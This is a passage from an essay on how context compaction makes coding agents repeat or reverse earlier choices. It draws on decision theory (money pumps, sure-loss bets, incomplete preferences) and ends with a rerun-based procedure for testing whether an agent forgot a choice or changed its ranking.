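Agents also repeated themselves with their normal memory. Kausik and colleagues counted a run as stagnant if consecutive queries overlapped heavily at least twice in a row. On the Wikipedia questions, this happened in 146 of 500 runs with ReAct and 115 with IRCoT. Both harnesses keep earlier steps in the context until it overflows, so many of these repeats were probably not due to forgetting. In one run, IRCoT had to name the mother of the screenwriter of *WarGames*. It retrieved a passage naming her in the second round, but searched for all ten rounds and answered incorrectly. The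 count may include some sensible searches, because two queries can share most of their words and differ in the one that matters.

Kausik and colleagues also tested an automatic stopping rule. If the queries are very similar and at most 30% of the passages are new for two rounds in a row, the rule ends the search and the agent must answer with what it has. With IRCoT on the code questions, the rule cut token use by 39% and raised accuracy by 16 points. That was the best case, and with ReAct's normal memory the rule slightly increased token use. Letting the model decide when to stop worked worse. On the same code questions, a prompt that favoured continuing made IRCoT use 159% more tokens than with no stopping rule. A neutral prompt cut token use by 56% but reduced accuracy by 5 points.

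The automatic rule lowered MemGPT's accuracy on the Wikipedia questions by 9 points when its memory had been wiped. Kausik and colleagues found that the rule was cutting off productive searches. One likely reason is that the rule counts a passage as old if the agent has ever retrieved it, even if the agent no longer has it. For an agent that has lost a passage, finding it again may be as useful as finding a new one.

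Another way to deal with repeated searches is to reduce how much context they use. The search agent in *CORE* (2026) gets a short reference in place of any passage that an earlier search already returned. The reference also shows the agent that it has seen the passage before. It is useful only if the agent still has the original passage or can open it again, and *CORE* includes a tool for reopening passages the agent has visited.

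## When undoing an earlier choice is rational

An agent has to estimate whether it has already acted when deciding whether to repeat an action, and it also has to estimate why it made a choice when deciding whether to undo it. Compaction often removes the reasons but leaves the result in a file, and that result is some evidence of what the agent once knew.

### A setting with no explanation

Suppose a coding agent finds that a program uses setting B. Based on the documentation in its context, the agent gives setting A a 0.7 probability of being better. B may just be the default, or the agent may have chosen it at an earlier step using a test that picks the better setting 90% of the time. The agent has no record of which happened. Let *q* be the probability the agent would assign, before seeing which setting is in place, to having made a deliberate choice at an earlier step.

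If the agent always installs A, it ends up with the better setting 70% of the time. If it leaves whatever it finds, it has the better setting 90% of the time when there was a test. When there wasn't, it keeps the default, which is better only 30% of the time. Leaving things alone is therefore the better plan if

0.9*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) > 0.7,

which means that *q* must exceed 2/3.

This threshold applies to the agent's estimate before it looks. Finding B should lower the estimate, because a test would probably have picked A. If the agent started at 2/3, it should be only about 40% sure after seeing B that an earlier step chose B. At that point, A and B are equally likely to be better. An agent that compared its updated estimate with 2/3 would undo too many good choices.

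Suppose *q* is 1/2. The agent should then replace B whenever it finds B, and about a quarter of the time it will be overruling a test. Those test results were right 79% of the time, so someone with the full log would often see the agent undo a good decision for no apparent reason. If the earlier step had left only the word "tested" beside the setting, without the results, the agent would end up with the better setting 80% of the time instead of 70%.

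The agent could also run the test again. If the better setting is worth 1 and A and B look equally likely to be better, a new test with independent errors is worth 0.4. If the agent knows that an earlier step tested B, a second test is worth only 0.11. So a record that a choice was deliberate raises the probability that the choice was right and also reduces the value of testing again.

An earlier choice is a less reliable guide if conditions have changed since it was made. Let *v* be the probability that they have changed so much that the old test is now no better than a coin toss. When *v* is 1/4, the probability that an earlier step chose B deliberately must reach 0.8, rather than 2/3, for the agent to leave B alone. When *v* is above 1/2, the agent should install A even if it is certain that an earlier step chose B deliberately.

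Hirshleifer and Welch (2002), in *An Economic Approach to the Psychology of Change*, model a person or firm that remembers its actions but not its reasons. In a stable environment, forgetting makes it more likely to continue old policies than it would be with full recall, which they call inertia. In a volatile environment, forgetting can make it less likely to continue them, which they call impulsiveness. Both can be the best response to a poor memory. An earlier version, Welch and Hirshleifer's *Institutional Memory, Inertia and Impulsiveness*, adds that a policy the firm has followed for a long time is better evidence than one it has followed briefly.

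### What past spending can reveal

An agent may also remember how much it spent on a project but not why it thought the project worthwhile. Economists usually advise ignoring money that can't be recovered, and call it a fallacy to finish a project because it has already cost a lot. Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, argue that this advice assumes a good memory. If an agent saw the cost before it started and still went ahead, a high cost suggests that it expected a high return.

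For example, suppose that a project's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that the agent starts only if the value exceeds the starting cost by at least 20. Later it forgets the value but remembers the starting cost. If it spent 10, the value must be between 30 and 100, or 65 on average. If it spent 60, the average is 90. If finishing turns out to cost 75, the agent should finish the project that cost 60 to start and abandon the one that cost 10. If it still remembered the value, it should ignore the starting cost.

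A high starting cost may instead be a sign that later costs will be high too, as when an oil company has drilled several dry wells. Baliga and Ely show that either effect can dominate.

Baliga and Ely tested the idea with an investment game in which the starting cost did not predict the finishing cost. When participants could see the project's value throughout, they tended to abandon projects that had been expensive to start. When they had to rely on memory, they were roughly 20–30% more likely to finish a project with a high starting cost than one with a low starting cost. The reversal fits the theory, but the bias in the first condition doesn't follow directly from it, since those participants did not have to infer the project's value. Baliga and Ely suggest that people may be applying a rule of thumb that works elsewhere.

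Organisations forget when their staff change. Baliga and Ely cite Lou Gerstner, who took over IBM in 1993 and kept to the restructuring plan of his predecessor, John Akers. On their reading, Gerstner lacked much of the information behind the plan but could infer some of it from the plan itself. Similarly, a coding agent that inherits a half-finished migration in a new session may lack much of the information behind it but can infer some from the work already done.

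### How sound steps can add up to a loop

An agent that overlooks the evidence in its own past choices can keep switching back and forth between the same options. Suppose one document favours option A by odds of 3 to 1, and a second, independent document favours B by the same odds. The right option is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and each switch reduces the payoff by 0.1. The agent's context holds only the document it read last.

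The agent reads the first document and finds B in place. It thinks A is right with probability 3/4, so a switch looks worth

3/4 − 1/4 − 0.1 = 0.4.

The agent switches to A. Later it reads the second document, sees that A is the current choice, and switches back by the same calculation. After ten switches it has lost as much as the right option is worth. If the agent could see both documents at once, the odds would cancel out and each option would have a probability of 1/2 of being right. Switching would then lose 0.1 and gain nothing, so the agent would never switch.

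Each switch is reasonable if the agent takes the option in place to be an arbitrary default. But if the agent knows that at each earlier step it chose the option favoured by the document it had just read, and it now finds B in place while the current document favours A, it can infer that the other document, which it has lost, favoured B.

An agent that knows its memory is like this should plan to follow the first document it reads and then leave things as they are. It doesn't need to know in advance that the documents conflict. If each document has a three-in-four chance of pointing to the right option, following the latest one is no more accurate than staying with the first, and it takes more work.

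The plan can allow exceptions for unusually strong evidence. Suppose the agent switches only when a document favours the other option by at least 9 to 1. If it later finds A in place and reads a document that favours B by 3 to 1, it will keep A. Two conflicting documents that both met the 9-to-1 threshold could still keep it switching back and forth, so the agent would also need a limit on switches or a note that it had already switched.

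Some instability may remain even in an agent that uses its memory as well as possible. *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts* (Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford, 2022) studies an agent whose memory can carry forward only a limited amount of information. Its forecasts vary randomly, and the bias in its beliefs keeps fluctuating however long it observes the world. Changes of mind alone are therefore poor evidence of incoherent preferences, although some loops of choices are irrational however much the agent forgets.

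### Changing a plan that later steps still follow

In the two-document loop, the agent reverses a choice because it has lost information. A harder case arises when the agent has good information now, wants to change its plan, and knows that it will soon forget both the information and the change. This happens in Piccione and Rubinstein's "match nature" tree, where the agent sees chance's move but forgets it before choosing L or R:

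| | Stop | Go on, then L | Go on, then R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance went left | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Chance went right | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The best plan is to stop if chance moves left, and to go on and choose R if it moves right, for an average payoff of 3. But once the agent sees that chance has moved left, it would rather go on and choose L, to get 3 instead of 2. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the agent would do better if it could postpone its decision until it had seen chance's move.

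But the new plan works only if the agent still remembers it at the second choice. If the agent goes on after left and then forgets why, it will follow the old plan, choose R and get −6. It may even be confident that R is correct, because under the old plan it goes on only after right, so it will infer from having gone on that chance went right. Battigalli makes this point with a modified version of the tree in which a second player makes the final choice. That player would take the first player's decision to go on as a signal that chance had gone right.

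Inferring from past choices helped with the setting and the documents, but it makes an unannounced change of plan worse, because the later step interprets the earlier steps using a plan they weren't following.

Battigalli's exception for situations that the old plan would never have produced avoids this problem. If the plan had been to stop in both cases, an agent facing the choice between L and R would know that it had dropped the plan. It could then look for a new plan that would explain why. In this tree it would find two, because going on is worthwhile after left if it then chooses L, and after right if it then chooses R.

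Halpern and Pass object to the proposed change for a different reason. An agent that follows the old plan after right and the new one after left will choose R in one case and L in the other, but no plan for this tree can prescribe both choices. If the agent can do this because it always knows which plan it is using, the tree misrepresents what the agent knows.

Halpern and Pass's own test lets an agent revise a later choice only if every situation in which it might face that choice comes after the present one. After seeing left, the agent can't revise the choice between L and R, because that choice also applies after right. The best plan passes this test, but so does a worse one in which the agent goes on after left, stops after right and chooses L, for an average payoff of 2.5. To rule out the worse plan, Halpern and Pass have the agent consider its two opening decisions together, as it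 would if it planned before chance moved.

The agent's best choice also depends on whether it remembers its plan. Suppose the payoffs after right were −6 for L and 3 for R, mirroring those after left. Two plans would then be best, each worth 2.5. An agent that forgot which one it had adopted would have no basis for choosing between L and R, so going on would be worth −1.5 on average. It would do better to stop in both cases and take 2.

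#### When memory is a choice

*Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) treats the agent as choosing a machine to play for it. The machine's state determines what it knows, including whether it has switched plans. More memory requires more states, which may lower the agent's utility, so forgetting can be rational. Under natural assumptions about how computation affects utility, planning in advance and reconsidering along the way lead to the same behaviour.

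The "match nature" tree shows why this is plausible. Suppose the agent can pay *m* after seeing left to carry a reminder to choose L. Continuing is then worth 3 − *m*, so the reminder is worth buying if *m* is below 1. At the outset, a plan to buy it after left has an expected value of 3 + (1 − *m*)/2, which also beats the old plan if *m* is below 1, so an agent that finds itself wanting the reminder could have planned to buy it.

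The reminder doesn't have to include the reasons for the choice. In Piccione and Rubinstein's battlefield example, an order can sometimes be delivered even when its explanation can't. Similarly, a coding agent that can't keep a long test report through compaction may still be able to save the line "choose L".

The note has to be reliable, though. If it survives with probability *s* and the agent otherwise reverts to R, going on after left is worth 3*s* − 6(1 − *s*), which exceeds the 2 from stopping only if *s* is above 8/9. An agent that expects to lose one note in five should therefore stick to the original plan, even though it knows the new one would be better if the note survived.

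#### Forgetting facts and forgetting actions

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that this conflict depends on what the agent forgets. If the agent isn't absent-minded and never forgets anything it knew about chance's moves, its best plan stays best at every step, even if it forgets its own actions. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) concentrates on games with A-loss recall, in which players forget only their own actions, because advance planning and later review agree there too.

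Masking old tool results keeps the record of an agent's actions but removes what the agent learned from them. For an agent that wants to change course, this is riskier than losing the list of actions and keeping the findings. If an agent has kept all its findings and lost only that list, but still abandons its best plan, an observer should look for an explanation other than forgetting, such as new information or an earlier mistake about which plan was best.

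### Whether a past choice settles the question

An agent that obeys an unexplained order from its earlier self trusts a decision it can no longer check. Philosophers disagree about what authority such a decision has.

Michael Bratman holds that forming an intention settles a question, and that a rational agent doesn't reopen it without a reason. People have too little time to weigh everything again at each moment, and they can't make further plans unless they can count on the earlier ones. Richard Holton develops a similar view of resolutions, which people make partly so that they will hold firm when tempted to reconsider. On this approach, an agent's rationality depends on whether it has good habits of reconsidering, though a good habit will sometimes keep it from noticing a better option.

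One can defend the view on the grounds that reopening questions has drawbacks, and that an agent with a sensible policy will often do better by leaving them closed. The driver who keeps to the plan he made at the bar relies on much the same principle. This defense is compatible with the common worry that merely deciding to do something can't make it a good idea.

When an agent finds a choice but not its reasons, forgetting the reasons therefore isn't enough to justify starting again. It decided partly so that it wouldn't have to keep them in mind. New information can usually justify reopening a question, but a forgetful agent has trouble telling what is new. In the two-document loop, each document looks new every time the agent reads it. A safer rule is to reopen the question only for information that the agent couldn't have had when it made the choice. Recording the date of the choice would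 help, because the agent could compare it with the document's date.

The opposing view, which Sarah Moss and Hedden both defend, is that rationality concerns only the present moment. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues that someone's past beliefs bear on what they ought to believe now only by affecting their present state of mind. Hedden also holds that people should treat evidence about their own beliefs at other times just as they treat evidence about other people's beliefs. Hedden's *Reasons without persons* applies the view to action as well.

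Hedden borrows an example from Frank Arntzenius about a traveller to Shangri La. A coin toss decides whether the traveller goes by the mountains or by the sea. Anyone who goes by sea has their memories replaced on arrival with false memories of the mountains. A traveller who goes by the mountains is certain of it on the way, but on arrival should be only 50% sure, because the memory would be the same in either case. The standard rule for updating beliefs would preserve the certainty, since the traveller has learned nothing new about the route. A coding agent that reads "confirmed earlier" in a summary has a similar reason for caution if the summariser would sometimes have written that even when nothing had been confirmed.

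On Hedden's view, people should defer to a past self who had better evidence, just as they would defer to a weather forecaster. An agent that finds setting B should therefore treat it like one left by a competent colleague. The calculation with the 2/3 threshold does this, and it doesn't depend on whether the same agent took the earlier step.

One objection is that this seems to permit endless changes of mind. Hedden describes Fickle Frank, a physicist who holds four different interpretations of quantum mechanics between breakfast and afternoon tea without gaining any evidence. Hedden answers that the same evidence requires the same beliefs, so Frank must be wrong for most of the day. Cassell (2025), in *Time-slice epistemology for Bayesians*, calls this kind of strategy an error theory. The strategy explains away the apparent need for rules that span time by offering rules for single moments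 that produce similar stability.

The strategy works less well for choices between equally good options. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose between two software libraries, records the choice, and later forgets everything except that the choice was arbitrary. On Bratman's view, the agent has settled the question and should not reopen it. On Hedden's view, the choice is no evidence that the chosen library is better, so the agent may choose again. In practice, the agent will usually have reason to keep the first library on either view, because code already depends on it and the work of rewriting that code is a present reason not to switch.

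They differ more over the two-document loop. Hedden compares some sequences of choices that leave a person worse off to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each act rationally and get a result neither wants. If the comparison applies to the loop, every step could be rational, however much the agent loses by switching. A follower of Bratman could say that the agent has a bad habit of reconsidering, even if each step looks reasonable on its own.

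The difference matters less than it seems for someone deciding how to run a coding agent. The loop wastes money even if every step is rational, and a standing instruction to leave earlier choices alone unless later evidence counts against them would stop it. The instruction would be in the context at every step, so even an agent that considers only the present moment would have to take it into account. It would also protect a decision if a summary had dropped the reasons for it, but not if the summary had dropped the decision itself.

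## When a loop or a sure loss shows incoherent preferences

The agent in the two-document loop keeps paying to switch because it sees only half of its evidence at a time. An agent that sees all its evidence can lose money in the same way if its preferences are incoherent, meaning that no single ordering of the options fits them all. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a job candidate in 1955 who could be a full professor on $5,000 (A), an associate professor on $5,500 (B) or an assistant professor on $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only a little pay, but prefers C to A because C pays so much more. The candidate starts with A and pays the dean a $20 bribe for each of three swaps, from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A. The candidate ends up with the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle,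 which philosophers call a money pump.

A sensible-looking rule can produce such a ranking. Suppose a coding agent compares software libraries two at a time and prefers whichever is better on at least two of three counts:

| Library | Speed | Size | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | worst | middle |
| B | middle | best | worst |
| C | worst | middle | best |

A beats B on speed and documentation, B beats C on speed and size, and C beats A on size and documentation. An agent that starts with A and considers one alternative at a time could migrate to C, then to B, then back to A, doing the work of three migrations to end up where it started.

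### Why a costly loop needs explaining

Suppose that an agent can see everything that bears on what its options are worth, that its ranking of outcomes stays fixed, and that every switch costs *c*. Let V(*x*) be the most it can expect if it is in state *x* and acts well from then on. Moving from *x* to *y* is worthwhile only if V(*y*) exceeds V(*x*) by at least *c*. For the loop from A to C to B and back to A, this means

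V(C) − V(A) ≥ *c*,

V(B) − V(C) ≥ *c*,

V(A) − V(B) ≥ *c*.

Each value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the left sides add to zero. The right sides add to 3*c*. If switching costs anything, the three conditions can't all hold, and the same is true of a loop of any length.

The proof doesn't depend on what the agent remembers. If the present state shows everything that matters, how the agent got there can't change what its options are worth. An agent that goes round a loop that leaves it worse off in these conditions has either made a mistake or has a ranking like the candidate's.

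The two-document loop is different because the missing document contains evidence about which option is right. The agent values its options on different evidence at each switch, so the gains it expects needn't add up to zero. When a loop of this kind leaves the agent worse off, forgetting can therefore excuse it only if the lost history is relevant to what the options are worth.

The agent might cycle through the three libraries only after compaction, because a record of its earlier migrations would have prompted it to stop. The underlying fault is still its circular ranking of the libraries, rather than its forgetting. The lost record held nothing about the libraries' merits, so restoring it would leave the ranking unchanged.

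Some loops don't show incoherent preferences. If switching is free, an agent that rates several options equally can move among them forever and lose nothing. The world may also change, as when someone takes a coat off at noon and puts it back on at dusk. Or the agent may gain something along the way. A delivery driver burns fuel and ends the day back at the depot, but has delivered the packages. A coding agent that tries all three libraries may return to the first with new measurements.

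Someone could excuse any loop by redescribing its stages. Gustafsson discusses a person who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home. This person may feel that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. "Staying at home" then covers two different outcomes, and the preferences no longer form a loop. To keep such redescriptions from excusing every loop, Gustafsson counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. An observer who applies this test to a coding agent has to judge which differences matter for the task, and can't do that from a log alone.

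### Agents that see the offers coming

The candidate treats each swap as if it were the last. An agent that looked ahead would see that if it accepted B, it would then pay to swap B for A and end up with A and less money. It would rather have C, so it would accept the first swap and refuse the second. Gustafsson accepts this objection to the simple pump and gives another pump that works on agents with foresight.

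Let A− be A minus a payment small enough that the agent still prefers A− to B. The agent holds A and knows that it will receive up to three offers. The first is to pay the small sum, which lets it keep A and ends the offers. If it refuses, it can swap A for B, and if it refuses again, it can swap A for C. It would accept the third offer because it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the first a choice between A− and B, so the agent pays, although it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. Its log would contain one small payment and no loop, so the absence of loops is weak evidence that an agent's preferences are coherent.

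The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* suggests that the agent could resolve to refuse all three offers. It objects to Gustafsson's assumption that the right choice at any moment depends only on what the agent can still get, which seems to make a remembered plan irrelevant. Gustafsson replies that an agent who refused the third offer would be keeping A while preferring C, all things considered, and that choosing against such a preference is irrational. If the agent changed its preferences in order to keep to the plan, that would suggest something was wrong with the old ones.

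The post conflates forgetting the past with thinking that only the future matters. An agent can remember its past perfectly well and still hold that view. But Gustafsson's assumption is nearly a literal description of an agent whose harness has deleted its history. Such an agent can't take account of offers it doesn't know it refused, unless a note or a standing instruction substitutes for memory.

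### Losses that come from beliefs

Gustafsson's arguments apply only to an agent that knows in advance what it will be offered, since losing to someone who knows more isn't a sign of irrationality. A forgetful agent often knows less than whoever is making the offers. Its beliefs may also lead it into losses even though its preferences stay the same.

Piccione and Rubinstein give a simple case. Chance goes left or right with equal probability. The agent then reaches a decision point once after left and twice after right, and can't tell any of the visits apart. At each visit, someone offers a bet that pays the agent $1.10 if chance went left and costs it $1 if chance went right. An agent that forms its beliefs by run gives left a probability of 1/2, values the bet at

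1/2 × 1.10 − 1/2 × 1 = 0.05,

and accepts. But after right it accepts twice, so over the whole run it can expect

1/2 × 1.10 − 1/2 × 2 = −0.45.

An agent that forms its beliefs by visits gives left a probability of 1/3, values the bet at −$0.30, and refuses.

Both agents simply want more money. The first goes wrong because it values one bet at a time while using beliefs that don't allow for the extra visit after right. If it assumed that accepting now meant accepting at every visit, it would calculate a loss of $0.45 and refuse. The same mismatch made the driver too keen to continue when he combined causal reasoning with beliefs by run.

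That agent still wins half the time, but a similar mismatch can produce a certain loss. Suppose the driver continues with probability 2/3 at each intersection. He then has a 2/3 chance of ending somewhere safe, either at home or at the motel. A bookmaker offers one bet at the bar and another at every intersection he reaches:

| | Safe | Disastrous area |
|---|---|---|
| Bet at the bar | +6 | −11 |
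| Bet at each intersection | −4 | +9 |
| Total for the trip | −2 | −2 |

On a safe trip, the driver passes both intersections, so he loses 4 twice. With beliefs by run, he gives a safe trip a probability of 2/3 both at the bar and on the road. Each bet then looks worth 1/3, and he accepts them all. With beliefs by visits, he raises the probability to 4/5 when he sees an intersection, because safe trips include more intersections. The second bet looks worth −1.4, so he refuses it.

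There is an exact condition for avoiding every scheme of this form. Let *s* be the probability he gives to a safe trip at the bar, and *t* the probability he gives to it at an intersection. If he judges each bet separately, he is immune exactly when

*t*/(1 − *t*) = 2*s*/(1 − *s*).

To see why this protects him, suppose the bet at the bar pays *a* for a safe trip and *b* otherwise, and each bet on the road pays *e* or *f*. He accepts both only if

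*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b* > 0 and *te* + (1 − *t*)*f* > 0.

Given the condition, the second inequality is equivalent to 2*se* + (1 − *s*)*f* > 0. Adding this to the first gives

*s*(*a* + 2*e*) + (1 − *s*)(*b* + *f*) > 0,

so the totals for the two kinds of trip can't both be negative. Beliefs by visits always meet the condition. This doesn't settle how he should drive, which also depends on whether he is choosing for one intersection or both.

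The passenger who refuses a $30 ticket at the start and then buys one at every intersection hasn't changed his preferences, though he may also seem to have. He isn't making a mistake either, because, as Aumann and colleagues point out, buying at the current intersection is the better choice whatever he does at the other one.

Their merely forgetful passenger comes closer to a sure loss. Suppose a car takes one of three equally likely routes. At one point the passenger can tell only that he is on the first or third route, and at another only that he is on the second or third. The third route passes both points, and by the time he reaches the second point he has forgotten the first. A ticket that pays $100 on the third route is worth $33.33 to him at the start and $50 at either point. He would therefore sell the ticket for $35 at the start and later buy it back for $49, losing $14 whichever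 route the car takes.

But a dealer who offers to sell him a ticket at every such point will sell him two on the third route. He then gains $37 on that route and loses $14 on each of the others, for an average gain of $3. To be sure of a profit, the dealer has to remember a sale that the passenger has forgotten. (If the passenger found the first ticket in his pocket, he would know that he was on the third route.)

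### Whether a sure loss is irrational

A Dutch strategy is a series of bets, made at different times, that guarantees a loss. Many philosophers have treated accepting one as a sign of irrationality, but David Christensen argued in 1991 that it need not be. Two people with different degrees of confidence will bet against each other, and a broker can take a fee from both, yet neither has to be irrational. Christensen saw no reason to hold one person at two times to a stricter standard.

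Bradley (2024), in *How to lose your memory without losing your money*, gives a weather example that is easy to adapt to forgetting. Someone who has seen the forecast is 90% sure that tomorrow will be cloudy and pays £9 for a ticket that returns £11 if it is. After forgetting the forecast, the same person is only 50% sure and pays £5 for a ticket that returns £10 if it isn't cloudy. Together, the bets lose £3 if it is cloudy and £4 if it isn't.

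Bradley agrees that forgetting can lead to guaranteed losses without irrationality, but thinks the worrying cases are those where the agent knows about all the bets whenever it makes one. In such cases, forgetful people who learn that the second bet would complete a sure loss can work out that the first was a bet on clouds, and that they therefore used to be more confident of clouds. They should trust that better-informed judgement, raise their confidence and refuse the second bet. An agent is open to this kind of exploitation only if neither its earlier nor its later self defers to the other, as might happen after a religious conversion. Briggs similarly distinguishes betting arguments that reveal incoherence from those that reveal only self-doubt.

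The defence won't help an agent that has no memory or record of the first bet and isn't told about it. That agent will lose its money, but the loss is evidence that its records are incomplete, not that its preferences are incoherent.

### Rankings with gaps

The loop criterion gives every state a numerical value, so it assumes that the agent can compare any two options. Some agents can't. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) imagines a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An agent may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither if someone adds a dollar to the egg. An indifferent agent would then prefer the egg with the dollar, so this agent's preferences are incomplete rather than indifferent. They are not circular.

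Such an agent also seems vulnerable to a pump. Suppose it prefers A to A− but can't compare B with either. In a coding project, A might be the current version of a library, A− an older version, and B a library with different strengths. The agent may swap A for B, since B isn't worse than A, and then swap B for A−, since A− isn't worse than B. It ends up with A−, even though it started with A and prefers A.

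Thornley's remedy is for the agent never to choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. Once it has given up A, it may keep B but may not take A−. The agent doesn't prefer A− to B, so the rule never makes it act against a preference here.

The same holds in general if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. Suppose the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than A, and leaves only Z, which the agent ranks below Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than A. Both outcomes of giving up A are then worse than keeping it, so an agent that foresaw the offers would have kept A.

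The rule requires the agent to know what it has turned down. If compaction removes the fact that the project used to have the current version of A, the agent sees only B and an offer of A−, and its ranking gives it no reason to refuse. Forgetting can therefore excuse this loss even though the agent knows everything about the merits of the libraries, because it needs the history to choose between options that its ranking leaves open.

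However, the agent doesn't have to keep the whole history. If it has turned down both A and A−, it can drop A− from its notes, because anything worse than A− is also worse than A. For the project, the single line "gave up the current version of A; take nothing worse" would be enough.

An agent with no notes could instead swap only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. It can follow this rule without memory because it can see what it has. The rule prevents the swap from A to B, but it also prevents some clear improvements. If the agent can reach A+, a better version of A, only by going through B, it will stay with A.

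It could also rely on foresight. Gustafsson argues that an agent that might later take A− in exchange for B shouldn't give up A in the first place, since it could end up worse off and can't end up with anything it prefers to A. That works for two offers, but Gustafsson has a series of four that catches the cautious agent. While it holds A, the agent can:

- pay a small sum to keep A and end the offers
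- pay a larger sum for the same thing
- swap A for B
- swap A for B−, a slightly worse version of B

The agent could refuse all four offers and keep A without paying. But it might take B− at the last offer, so a cautious agent would take B at the third. At the second offer, it might then either pay the larger sum or wait for B, so a cautious agent would pay the small sum at the first offer.

Under Thornley's rule, an agent that had refused to pay the small sum would never pay the larger one, so it would have no reason to pay at the start. A forgetful agent that decides afresh at each offer can't count on refusing the larger payment later, so the first payment is a sensible precaution. A standing instruction to refuse all four offers would be cheaper, though.

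### Objections to the rule

Gustafsson would reject the rule. Once the agent has B, having had A is a sunk cost, and only the remaining options should count. Thornley instead asks whether capable artificial agents will end up with complete preferences, whatever rationality requires of them. An agent that can avoid losses with a rule it never minds following has little reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. This seems right as an answer to Thornley's question, for agents with a reliable record of their past.

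Wentworth and Lorell argue that such agents do have a reason. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), they imagine themselves sharing a pizza and changing the topping only when both of them prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth vetoes replacing mushroom with anchovy, and Lorell vetoes replacing anchovy with pepperoni. So they may keep mushroom even when those two trades together would get them pepperoni.

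Their solution is a contract made before any offers arrive. Wentworth and Lorell each give up a different veto with some probability, and they set the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. They conclude that a system with gaps of this kind has an incentive to fill them in. The proposal also suits a forgetful agent, because a completed ranking can stay in its standing instructions and doesn't grow with the number of offers it has refused.

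The argument depends on the pair accepting only immediate improvements, and an agent with gaps in its preferences doesn't have to follow that rule. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) describes an agent that compares whole plans. It rules out any plan it ranks below another available plan or below an option it had earlier, then chooses freely among the rest. Petersen proves that such an agent never follows a plan when it could have followed one it prefers. With backward induction, the result also covers uncertainty.

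Another worry is that each refusal restricts what the agent may accept later, until it behaves as though its ranking were complete. This matters because Thornley hopes to use gaps in an AI system's preferences to keep it willing to shut down. Petersen replies that following one of several acceptable plans doesn't mean preferring it, and compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone the other way. When the agent meets options it had never considered, its later behaviour may fill in some gaps, but Petersen proves a limit on how many. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule merely moves all the narrowing to the first step.

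To walk straight to hay or water, a mule has to remember which one it chose. Suppose the hay and the water are five metres away on opposite sides, and the mule forgets its choice after every metre and picks a direction at random. It will walk 25 metres on average before it reaches either one, even though none of its steps go against its preferences.

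## Testing whether an agent forgot or changed its ranking

An agent that chooses A and later switches to B may have lost the record of its choice, it may have an unstable ranking of the options, or it may never have cared which one it got. Someone studying a person could do little more than ask why they switched, but an experimenter can restart a software agent from before the switch, change what it has on record, and see what it does, as many times as necessary.

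### The procedure

The experimenter first saves a copy of the run from just before the repeat or reversal. The copy should include the agent's files as well as its context, since the files may hold traces of what it did. If the harness compacted the context well before the reversal, the copy should come from just before the compaction. The agent took the steps in between with part of its record missing, so those steps may already have moved it towards the reversal, and restoring the record afterwards wouldn't undo their effect.

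The experimenter then restarts the copy many times in each of four conditions:

- Full record: everything that happened in the run
- Cut record: whatever the harness left after compaction
- Choice only: the cut record plus a line such as "Chose library A"
- Choice and reasons: the cut record plus a line such as "Chose library A because B can't read the old files"

For a repeat, the added line would be "Ran raise.py" in one condition and "Ran raise.py: 412 prices raised" in the other.

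The options and the wording of the task must stay the same, because even an irrelevant sentence can change a model's choice. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models pick one of several candidates, such as films, and name something missing from a rival's profile, then added a sentence to one profile and asked again. With six candidates, when the added sentence was irrelevant, the model switched to the candidate whose profile contained it more often if it had criticised that candidate than if it hadn't mentioned it. A fair comparison should therefore add an irrelevant line of similar length to the cut record.

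Rastogi mainly wanted to know whether the stated reason mattered. In one set of runs, the model switched to the rival more often when given the missing fact than when given an irrelevant sentence, with an odds ratio of 3.57. Two other sets showed no clear difference. So if stating the reasons fails to restore a choice, the agent may still have forgotten them, because they may not have been what produced the choice.

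Identical reruns also differ. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten evaluations of each agent with unchanged settings. The scores varied even at temperature zero, where a model should in theory always give the same output. For one agent built on Qwen3-32B, the variation was 1.2% at temperature zero and 0.7% at 0.6. Those scores average over many tasks, and a single decision can vary much more. Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that the record of one successful run may not show whether another would end the same way.

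The experimenter needs enough reruns to distinguish a real effect from this scatter. An agent that keeps its choice 70% of the time will keep it in five or fewer of ten reruns about 15% of the time, and that result could easily be mistaken for an effect of the record. Woolford and Suzuki planned 35 runs per condition, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 70%. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for compaction, leaves out tasks that the agent already fails, so that ordinary variation is less likely to be mistaken for damage from compaction. It also cuts successful runs at several points, so the result doesn't depend on a single point.

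The experimenter first has to decide what counts as the same choice. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the sequence of tools an agent calls from the details it passes to them, and predicts that the sequence will be much more stable. For example, two runs that both call an installation tool but install different libraries match in the tool they call and differ in the details they pass to it.

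### What each pattern suggests

The table gives the rate of reversals to expect in each condition, and a follow-up check.

| Explanation | Full record | Cut record | Choice only | Choice and reasons | Follow-up check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgot the choice | rare | common | rare | rare | Plant a record of the opposite choice |
| Forgot the reasons | rare | common | common | rare | Swap the reasons for irrelevant text |
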